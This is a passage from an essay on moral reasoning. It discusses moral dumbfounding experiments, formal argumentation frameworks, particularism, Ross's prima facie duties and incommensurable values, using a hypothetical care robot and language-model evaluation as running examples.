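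Their second study reproduced the interview with 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. The students chose reasons from a list and could add others. The interviewer then told them that "no harm has occurred or will occur". Nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons from the list fell from 2.0 to 0.3. Fifteen of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, most of them after hearing the interviewer's argument.

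When Royzman and colleagues asked again, none of the 21 students who seemed dumbfounded could believe that the act would have no bad consequences. The students had also withdrawn reasons that the interviewer had not attacked. "It could have harmed them" is still a reason when no harm occurs, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has still done something wrong. The interviewers pointed out this inconsistency to 17 students, who all agreed that they should not have dropped these reasons. Most said they had felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to assume there was no harm.

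The third study followed 53 students over a semester and looked for people who truly had no reasons.

| Group | Students |
|---|---|
| Took part | 53 |
| Believed the act was harmless, and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone | 14 |
| Of these, had said that the act was not OK | 4 |
| Meant this as their own moral view | 3 |
| Kept the verdict and left the inconsistency unresolved | 1 |

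Royzman and colleagues conclude that the rate of dumbfounding is one in 53, which does not differ significantly from zero. Dividing by all 53 participants makes their case look stronger than it is. Only those who had a verdict and no reasons for it could show whether people keep a verdict once their reasons have gone, and there were three of them, too few to estimate a rate. One kept the verdict, one gave it up, and one gave up the principle that only harm makes such an act wrong.

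A better argument for their view is that verdicts and reasons went together. Only four of the 14 students without reasons disapproved, compared with about 32 of the other 39, judging by the published percentages. Students' ratings of their own disgust did not predict their verdicts once Royzman and colleagues controlled for whether the students believed the relationship would survive, which counts against Haidt's explanation. However, the students gave their verdicts four weeks before anyone asked them about harm. Some may have decided that the act was wrong and then inferred that it must do damage. Royzman and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that a sincere belief in harm is a reason wherever it came from. That is true, but a reason inferred from a verdict did not produce that verdict.

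Other experiments have found rates of dumbfounding below 68% but higher than Royzman and colleagues found. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) report two studies in which 20% and 16% of participants admitted to having no reasons. The figures rise to 32% and 24% if we include people who wrote only that the act was "just wrong" or something similar. Royzman and colleagues would not count these people, because students in their second study who began with such statements could, when asked, expand them into a rule, such as that incest is wrong in itself.

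The dispute is therefore about what counts as having a reason. In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh and colleagues object that ticking a reason on a list is weak evidence that a person's judgement rests on it. They also require the person to give the reason unprompted and apply it consistently in other cases. In their first study, they excluded only people who had both stated a reason themselves and endorsed it, and still found dumbfounding.

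Consistency is a fair test of whether someone accepts a warrant in Toulmin's sense, because a warrant supports the same inference in other cases. A student who says that Julie and Mark should not risk their relationship ought to have some doubts about siblings who risk theirs by opening a restaurant together. If he has none, the risk cannot be his whole reason. Failing the test does not prove that he has no reason, because he may have a more specific warrant that he has not put into words.

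The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* quote a report by Haidt and Björklund (2008) that keeping people's minds busy made them more dumbfounded without changing their judgements or how easily they could be persuaded. This suggests that stating reasons takes effort that reaching the verdict does not. The result would also be expected if people had thought about incest before and remembered their conclusion better than their reasons for it.

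### Opposing reasons and changed minds

In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) tested whether people change a moral decision when they read reasons after making it. Participants chose between the two options in a moral dilemma, then read reasons for the option they had chosen, reasons for the other option, or both, and decided again. They seldom changed their decisions, even after reading only opposing reasons.

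This suggests that a robot may struggle to talk people out of a moral mistake. It doesn't clearly show that reasons had no influence on the first decision. A moral dilemma has good reasons on both sides, so participants may well have considered the opposing ones before choosing, in which case reading them would add no new argument. The facts of a dilemma are also usually fixed, so the reasons participants read afterward can change only how much weight they give each side.

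A new fact might have more effect, as the daughter's offer to drive did for Anna. An experiment could ask participants for their main reason and then supply a fact that defeats it. If they still kept their verdicts, this would be much stronger evidence that the stated reason did not determine the verdict. Researchers tried this in the dumbfounding interviews, but the students did not believe the new facts.

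Moral judgements also change without any argument. Rehren (2020) compared how stable people's answers were over time on dilemmas in which one person may be sacrificed to save others, and on two questionnaires about moral values. Answers to all three were about equally stable. When answers did change, the changes were hard to explain as people changing their minds in response to reasons, and some may be noise.

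Other results give more support to the idea that reasons affect moral verdicts. PsyPost describes experiments by Ng, Luke and Gawronski in which thinking about the reasons for a choice made people more sensitive to moral norms. The researchers did not control which reasons came to mind, so they cannot tell whether particular arguments caused the effect or whether people just took more care. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) studied education over a longer period than a single dilemma. According to the title of their paper, "Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition". If so, arguments may influence moral verdicts mainly by changing how people approach the next question, which an experiment that measures one decision twice in a single session would miss.

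### Persuading and justifying

One of Rahwan and colleagues' suggestions shows why a good description of human reasoning can be a poor standard. Since an objection lowers people's confidence even after it has been refuted, they advise an artificial agent that wants to persuade somebody not to raise objections, even ones it can answer. This probably works. But suppose the care robot wants to convince Ruth's family that it was right to tell Daniel where she was. If it doesn't mention that the sprinklers may have set off her wristband, its account will be more persuasive but will justify the decision less well. The family would want to know that the robot had considered the sprinklers and had a reply.

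The dumbfounding studies do not discredit argument as a standard either, just as people's mistakes in arithmetic do not discredit arithmetic. Even if every student had condemned Julie and Mark out of disgust, we could still ask whether a good argument supports the verdict.

Human judgements have some bearing on the standard when researchers have little other evidence. Rahwan and colleagues point out that theorists have mostly chosen between semantics by consulting their own intuitions about examples or general principles. If two experts disagree about whether contradictory reports can jointly restore an argument, the considered judgement of 60 students who have discussed such a case is worth having. But that judgement is about enzymes or news reports, and a care home would want to know whether people judge the same way when a mistake could leave Ruth lying in the garden.

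### What to ask of a language model

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce a verdict and a justification in the same stream of text. *MoReBench* (2025) is a benchmark that evaluates how they reason about moral questions as well as which outcome they recommend. This is better than grading the answer alone, because a model can recommend the right action for a bad reason. But a high mark for reasoning shows that the stated reasoning would justify the verdict, and doesn't show whether it influenced the verdict.

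Suppose the care home replaces its robot's rules with a language model, which tells Daniel that it cannot say where Ruth is because she has not agreed. A grader could find nothing wrong with this. The model might nevertheless have refused because Daniel sounded impatient, or because it refuses all requests about residents. The experiments on people suggest several ways to find out:

- Change the fact that the argument relies on. If Ruth has signed the form, the model should no longer refuse for this reason.
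- Change something that the argument makes irrelevant, such as Daniel's tone. If the verdict changes while the explanation stays the same, the explanation has left something out.
- Apply the stated warrant to another case. A model that cites Ruth's consent should also consider consent when a caller asks about her medication.
- Add an objection and then refute it. The verdict should change and change back, as Anna's did.

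A model could pass all four tests without using the argument it states. A robot trained with AJAR might too, if its habits happened to depend on the right facts. Passing would still be useful to the care home, because it would mean the stated argument predicts what the model will do in similar cases. To learn whether the written reasoning affects the answer, a tester could alter the reasoning before the model answers, for instance by inserting the false statement that Ruth has agreed, and see whether the answer changes to match.

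The second study by Royzman and colleagues suggests caution in questioning such a model. Students in the study withdrew good reasons because an interviewer seemed to expect it, but they did not change their verdicts. If a language model likewise drops its reason when a tester contradicts it, the tester learns how the model responds to contradiction, not whether the reason mattered to the verdict. A better test of that is to change the facts about Ruth and leave the model's explanation alone.

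## Objections to treating morality as argument structure

Suppose the care robot passes all these tests, so the argument it gives Daniel determines what it does. It could still act wrongly, because that argument may have defeated only the objections somebody thought to enter.

### Objections that nobody entered

Ruth sleeps badly and asks the robot to play the radio in her room all night. The robot has three arguments to consider:

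- **a:** The robot should play the radio, because Ruth has asked for it and it helps her sleep.
- **b:** It should not, because the night porter would not hear the alarm over the noise.
- **c:** The alarm also flashes a light on the porter's desk, so he would notice it anyway.

Argument c attacks b, and b attacks a. The grounded extension is {a, c}, so the robot plays the radio. Maurice lies awake in the next room until morning. A stroke left him unable to speak, so he has not complained. Let d be the argument that the radio keeps Maurice awake and that Ruth could use headphones. If d attacks a and nothing attacks d, the grounded extension becomes {c, d}, and the robot should not play the radio aloud.

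Both computations are correct. Dung defines acceptability relative to a given set of arguments and attacks, and adding an attacker that nothing attacks will always turn an accepted argument into a rejected one. A proof that the robot computes extensions correctly would also hold for the graph without Maurice.

One reply is that the right action is the one whose argument would be accepted in a graph of every good argument. This separates being right from being accepted in the robot's graph. But nobody can compute with such a graph, and most of ethics consists of deciding which arguments are good enough to belong in it.

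A more practical reply is to let people contest the graph. The home could publish it, invite residents, relatives and staff to add arguments, and recompute the extension each time. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, suggest that a machine sharing authority with a human operator could also help, by presenting arguments for and against each decision from ethical frameworks the operator might not have considered. They found that a formal model still contains subjective choices but makes them easier to find. Once somebody mentions Maurice, anyone can see which argument was missing from the radio graph, which would be much harder if the robot had merely learned a habit of playing the radio.

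However, Maurice cannot submit an argument himself, so the procedure needs somebody to speak for him, or a standing question such as "Who else can hear this?" People can also add bad arguments to an open graph. If a visitor enters "Radios bring bad luck" as an attack on argument a, it defeats a until somebody replies. The home would therefore need an editor to decide which arguments to admit, and the editor could leave Maurice out again.

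### Reasons that change sides

Each argument depends on a warrant, which is a general rule, but moral particularists deny that moral thought depends on general principles. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, quoted in PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism*, holds that the same fact can favour an act in one situation, have no bearing on it in a second and count against it in a third.

Cullity and Holton discuss the usual example, enjoyment, in *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002). If the residents would enjoy a film, that is a reason to show it, but if they enjoy mimicking Maurice's attempts to speak, their enjoyment makes the mimicry worse.

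McDowell (1979) claims in *Virtue and Reason* that no set of rules can capture a mature moral outlook. However carefully people drew up a code, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike them as wrong, even though they had not changed their minds about anything.

Horty (2007), in *Reasons as Defaults*, responds to Dancy with a logic of general rules that have exceptions. The review *Reasons as Defaults* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, which covers his later book of the same name, summarises the central idea: reasons are the premises of the default rules that a reasoner actually uses. On this approach, the care home could have two defaults:

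- δ₁: the residents enjoy an activity ⇒ help them do it.
- δ₂: the residents enjoy an activity and it is cruel ⇒ stop them.

Cruelty also undercuts δ₁. When the residents want a film, δ₁ applies, and their enjoyment is a reason to help. When they mimic Maurice, δ₁ no longer applies, so their enjoyment is not a reason to help, and δ₂ gives the robot a reason to stop them. The force of enjoyment has changed with the context, as Dancy says it can, but the rules are general and have stayed the same. Dancy would say that the enjoyment itself counts against the mimicry, whereas here the reason against it is the combination of enjoyment and cruelty, but the robot acts the same way on either description.

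The same reason can have different effects in different cases without refuting general rules. In Holton's example, lime improves a compost heap that is too acid and harms one that is already alkaline, yet a few principles about what worms need explain both effects. To show that morality has no such principles, a particularist must also claim that infinitely many considerations could bear on a moral verdict.

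### Can anyone finish the list of exceptions?

Particularists support this further claim with what Holton calls the supersession argument. For any principle on which actions with certain features are good, we can think of another feature that would make such an action bad. If we amend the principle to allow for that feature, we can think of yet another, and so on.

If the process never ends, no finite set of principles gives the right verdict in every case. Holton accepts this, but he notices that each correct verdict might still follow from *some* finite set of true principles. The two claims differ only in the order of their quantifiers, where X is a finite set of true moral principles and v is a correct moral verdict:

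- ∃X ∀v (X and the non-moral facts entail v), which he rejects.
- ∀v ∃X (X and the non-moral facts entail v), which he accepts.

He compares the situation to arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved that no finite set of axioms yields all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods, but we do not conclude that arithmetic is arbitrary or impossible to learn.

The second claim seems to conflict with the fact that deductive logic is monotonic. If Anna's promise entailed that she should go to Ben's, the neighbour's injury could not change that. Holton's solution is to add a premise that the facts mentioned are all the relevant ones. Anna's argument then runs as follows:

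1. Anna promised to be at Ben's at six.
2. Someone who has promised to do a thing should do it, if nothing else is relevant.
3. Nothing else is relevant.
4. Therefore, Anna should be at Ben's at six.

When the neighbour knocks, premise 3 is false. The argument is still valid, but it no longer gives Anna a reason to believe its conclusion.

Argumentation frameworks rely on a similar unstated premise. The grounded extension includes every argument that nothing in the graph attacks, but accepting those arguments is justified only if the graph contains all the relevant attackers. The first radio graph went wrong because it left out at least one.

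Horty's defaults have the same limitation, since an undercutter works only if somebody has written it down. Bonnemains and colleagues raise this objection to non-monotonic logics in general. A modeller can list every exception for a closed set of inputs, such as the 384 cases the wearable robot distinguishes, but those inputs don't cover everything that could matter. If the colleague beside Nadia has been following her home from work, for example, none of the 384 cases includes that fact.

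A default handles unlisted exceptions by presuming that circumstances are normal. Vayrynen (2004) argues in *Particularism and Default Reasons* that "normal" here cannot mean "frequent". Suppose every current resident of a home has agreed that relatives may know where they are. The privacy rule then has an exception in every case in the home's records, but it is still the right default for somebody who moves in tomorrow. A program that learned its defaults by counting cases would tell callers where the new resident was.

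The modeller must also decide which facts to include. If any fact could be a reason in a suitable context, pain and shoelace colour seem equally eligible. Some particularists therefore say that certain facts are reasons by default. *Turning on Default Reasons* argues that most ways of distinguishing default reasons from other facts are either implausible or do not help the particularist. A modeller who accepts general principles can include pain in the graph and leave out shoelace colour until someone explains why it matters.

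Dancy thinks we can manage without principles. In a passage quoted in *Ethics without Principles* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), he says that we can generally rely on people to do what is right in the circumstances, just as we rely on them to act sensibly without giving them principles of rationality. Ruth's family may well trust an experienced nurse in this way. They have no comparable experience of the robot, but with written rules they at least know what it is supposed to do.

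Holton distinguishes between using principles to find out what is right and using them to justify it to ourselves or others. He thinks they are of little use for finding out, because we can never be sure which set of principles to start with. Principles can help the manager explain to Ruth's family why the robot told Daniel where Ruth was, but they help the robot less at four minutes past three, when it still has to decide.

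### Noticing what matters

A robot needs a description of the situation before it can apply any rule, and finding the right one may be harder than applying the rule. McDowell considers somebody who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. She knows that the party would be fun and that the friend needs her, and either fact could move her to act. He explains her decision in two stages. First, her idea of how to live leads her to see the friend's trouble as the important fact. Then this fact and her concern for her friend lead her to comfort the friend. Data and a warrant can represent only the second stage.

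Lawrence Blum describes two people sitting on a train, only one of whom notices that a woman standing with heavy shopping bags is uncomfortable. Iris Murdoch describes a woman who comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous instead of undignified, although the daughter-in-law has not changed. Neither example depends on anyone making a mistake in an argument.

Ruth's refusal of her pill could be a case of this kind. The value-driven robot registers the refusal and warns her that it will notify the overseer. A nurse might notice that Ruth has also left her toast and eaten only soup, realise that swallowing hurts her, and ask for the medicine in liquid form. The robot correctly ranked six actions by its principle, but they did not include asking for liquid medicine.

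Defenders of argumentation can reply that it takes perceived features as input. A sensor or a trained classifier detects "trouble swallowing", and the arguments determine what follows from it. GenEth already separates these steps, since, as Alcaraz and colleagues describe it, experts first decide which features are ethically relevant in a given domain. Bonnemains and colleagues note that a machine must recognise a dilemma before it can reason about one, and they set the problem of recognition aside.

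This division of labour is reasonable, but accepting it is a large concession. If two robots have the same graph and only one can tell that Ruth is in pain, that robot will treat her better, and the graph doesn't explain why.

Arguments can still help an agent notice what matters. When people disagree about a hard case, one of them may eventually say "Don't you see?" McDowell points out that the speaker can often add something, such as a better description of the case or a remark about the point of the disputed concept. He counts these as appeals to reason even though they do not compel agreement as a proof does. Similarly, a robot's list of critical questions could include "Why did she refuse?", which might lead it to check what Ruth had eaten. The designer has to think of the question, but asking one general question can uncover many facts that nobody listed.

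McDowell also doubts that good people weigh every consideration on both sides. For a courageous person, the reason to stay "silences" the danger rather than outweighing it, so the danger is no reason to leave at all. A good night porter would likewise not weigh his film against Ruth's privacy. An undercutter can represent this, but a low weight cannot, because enough small pleasures could add up to a reason for telling Daniel where she is.

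### What Anna still owes Ben

Anna's promise differs from the porter's film because it still matters after she decides to drive her neighbour to hospital. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, discusses almost the same case, in which he has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could instead help the victims of a serious accident. He thinks he should help them, but that we do not "for a moment cease to recognize" a prima facie duty to keep the promise. He adds that we should somehow make it up to the person we promised. Ross thinks competing obligations stay in force, whereas Richard Price had written in the eighteenth century that a large enough public benefit may set them aside.

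Dung's semantics are closer to Price's view. Once the argument from the injury defeats the argument from the promise, the argument from the promise is outside the grounded extension, just as it would be if Ben had told Anna not to worry about tonight. If she consulted only the extension, she would drive off without telling Ben, and he would keep waiting for her to help with the sofa.

Bernard Williams made the underlying objection by comparing duties with beliefs. Someone who discovers that one of two conflicting beliefs is false stops believing it, but someone who has to break one of two conflicting duties may reasonably go on regretting it, even after choosing correctly. Formal argumentation began as a way of deciding what to believe, which helps explain why it gives a losing argument no remaining force.

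Weighing models do better because, as Alcaraz and colleagues point out, being outweighed is different from being defeated, and an outweighed promise still counts.

But the promise's weight doesn't tell Anna what she owes. When Sam gave the cake to his niece, the pleasure he would have had from eating it still counted as a reason to keep it, but he owes nobody anything for that. Anna owes Ben something because she promised him. A modeller should therefore record whom each duty is owed to, and whether a competing reason outweighed the duty or that person released the agent from it.

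With this information, a further argument can represent the obligation that remains. Anna promised Ben that she would come and she is not coming, so she should tell him and offer to help another day. Nothing attacks this argument, so even the grounded extension accepts it. However, one of its data, that she is not coming, is available only after she has decided what to do. The program must evaluate the graph, record her decision and evaluate the graph again, much as it would for a contrary-to-duty obligation.

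What would discharge the duty depends on its source. Ross's duties of reparation rest on a previous *wrongful* act, but Anna was right to help her neighbour. Her duty to Ben is better understood as part of keeping faith with him, which Ross lists separately under duties of fidelity. She owes him an explanation and perhaps another evening, but no admission of guilt. The porter who told Daniel where Ruth was does owe Ruth an admission of guilt.

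Horty's logic can also represent some duties that survive a conflict. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he derives what somebody ought to do in two ways. One requires only that some extension supports the action, which allows conflicting obligations, while the other requires every extension to support it. When the neighbour only wants a lift to his appointment, which Anna has not ranked against the sofa, the first method gives her two obligations and the second gives her none. Under the first, she will break an obligation whatever she does and have something to make up for. Neither method preserves her duty to keep the promise in the case of the cut hand, because ranking the injury above the sofa leaves only one extension, which does not include the promise.

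### Values without a common scale

Ross lists prima facie duties but gives no principle for reaching an overall verdict when they conflict. He compares the problem to judging a poem that is beautiful in some respects and not in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* therefore describes him as a generalist about prima facie duties and a particularist about overall duty. One could take warrants from his list, but many of these systems also need an ordering, which the list does not provide.

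Perhaps no complete ordering of ethical considerations exists. Bonnemains and colleagues reject the claim that a machine could be "more ethical" than a person, partly because it assumes that all ethical considerations fit on a single scale. Philosophers call values incommensurable if they have no common measure.

Suppose the trustees of a care home can spend a legacy on a garden or on weekly concerts. Both would be good for the residents, in different ways, and after a long discussion the trustees think neither is better. A builder then offers to add a free bench to the garden. The garden with the bench is clearly better than the garden without it, but most of the trustees still don't think it is better than the concerts. If the garden and the concerts had been exactly equal, the bench would have made the garden the better option.

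A system that gives each option a total score can't represent this judgement. Two scores are either equal or unequal, and if they are equal, any improvement to one option breaks the tie. MAPEC aims for a complete order over scenarios, which rules out the trustees' view for the same reason.

An argumentation framework can represent the trustees' judgment. Let C be the argument for the concerts, G the argument for the plain garden, and G⁺ the argument for the garden with the bench. C and G attack each other, as do C and G⁺, while G⁺ attacks G but not the reverse. The preferred extensions are {C} and {G⁺}. The trustees may therefore choose the concerts or the garden with the bench, but not the plain garden, which matches their judgment.

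A supporter of complete orderings can answer that one option is slightly better and the trustees don't know which. The example does not rule this out. But if the designer insisted on a number, the trustees would have to make one up, so leaving the options unranked more accurately describes what they know.

Incomplete orderings can leave people worse off when they decide in stages. The trustees might first give up the garden with the bench (G⁺) for the concerts, and a month later, after the builder's offer has lapsed, give up the concerts for the plain garden (G). Each change is permissible if they compare only the two options available at the time, but after both changes they have lost a bench and gained nothing. Keeping G⁺ in the graph prevents this if the builder would renew his offer, because G⁺ still attacks G. Otherwise, the trustees should have considered the bench before giving it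 up.
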